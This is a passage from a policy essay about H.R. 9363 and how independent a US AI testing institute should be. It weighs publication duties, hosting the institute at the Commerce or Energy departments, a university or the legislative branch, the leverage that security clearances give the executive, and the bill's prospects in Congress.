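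A director who feared dismissal could meet the duty to publish by releasing a bland summary on time, and a court would be reluctant to judge whether it was candid enough. H.R. 9363 would require publications to follow NIST's internal review procedures, which would help prevent careless work but not pressure from a superior who wanted softer conclusions.

The main drawback of a fixed publication rule is that it could reduce the institute's access to models. Car companies cannot keep their vehicles from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which buys them from dealers, crashes them and, as AP notes, shares the results with the public. An AI institute can do the equivalent only after a model's release. If every test before release led to a public report, some developers might decline to sign an agreement. But the rule would spare the director from deciding each time whether to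 offend a company. Developers would know the terms in advance, and a company that stayed out while its competitors took part would have to explain why.

### A host outside the ministry

Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving the institute from the Commerce Department to the departments of Energy, War or State. Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which may conflict with finding faults in a leading American product. The Energy Department has supercomputers and experience with national security work. But after a move, the director would still serve under a cabinet secretary and be just as easy to dismiss. H.R. 9363 would allow but not require the commerce secretary to study a move within the department.

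Hosting the institute at a university, as Singapore does, would put more distance between it and ministers, and academic researchers expect to publish. But the government would have more funding to threaten at a university with many grants than at an institute with one budget line. In April 2025 the Trump administration froze more than $2 billion in grants to Harvard during a dispute over how the university was run, a freeze that a judge ruled unlawful in September. A university president in that position might sacrifice a small testing centre to protect the medical school. AI companies also fund university research, so the university could be reluctant to quarrel with them.

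Congress could put the institute in the legislative branch, alongside the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The head of GAO serves a single 15-year term, and only Congress can remove them. The White House budget office does not apportion GAO's money. An institute in the legislative branch would fit the *Slaughter* exception, which covers bodies that help Congress, better than any office in an executive department would.

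An institute that answered to Congress could never regulate, because the Supreme Court held in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws. It would also be exposed to changes in the majority, as the Office of Technology Assessment was. It might have more trouble getting information from the executive, and developers might hesitate to give their models to a body whose overseers hold televised hearings.

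### The case against insulation

Testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon requires weapons information that governments keep secret. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the security clearances and capacity to replace government reviews. Secrecy still does not rule out an outside host. The University of California ran the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory on its own from 1943 to 2006, although the laboratory depended on government money and its staff needed government clearances.

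The executive could get round any protection from dismissal by withholding the director's security clearance. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of a decision to deny a clearance. A director with a five-year term but no clearance could stay in office yet be unable to read the institute's classified reports. An institute that needed classified information could reduce this risk by keeping enough unclassified work to function without that information.

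Speed also matters, as Burnham's quick response to the British directors' letter suggests. Protected officials can still talk to politicians often, as the chair of the Federal Reserve does with the treasury secretary. But ministers may tell these officials less, because ministers cannot dismiss an official who uses something said in confidence against them.

An isolated institute may also find that nobody acts on its work. H.R. 9363 sensibly addresses this by giving the director a right to take part in any White House process on AI policy and to send recommendations directly to the National Security Council. A right to attend costs almost nothing and, at least on paper, does not depend on the president's goodwill. It would be worth more to a director with some protection from dismissal, who could disagree with others in a meeting and still expect to attend the next one.

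Kilgore's democratic objection is weaker against a body that only tests and reports, but it grows stronger as governments rely more on the results. If a law blocked every model that failed the institute's tests, the choice of tests would in effect be a policy decision, even if a different agency signed the order.

### Votes in the next Congress

The House science committee approved H.R. 9363 unanimously on 25 June 2026. By mid-September neither it nor the related AI bills had reached the House floor. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that Obernolte hoped to combine them for a vote in December. On 24 November, Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported that he still hoped to pass the legislation before the new Congress met on 3 January 2027. The version described in that article would give the institute $100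 million a year for three years, as in the June draft.

Bills that have not passed by then will lapse, and Democrats will decide which to bring back. The institute may be better funded under them. Zoe Lofgren, the science committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported Obernolte's $100 million amendment, according to FedScoop. It is less certain that the parties will cooperate on the wider package. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte.

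Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, so if everyone voted, Democrats would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. More money or a duty to publish might not provoke a veto. Protection from dismissal probably would, given how hard the administration fought against it in *Slaughter*.
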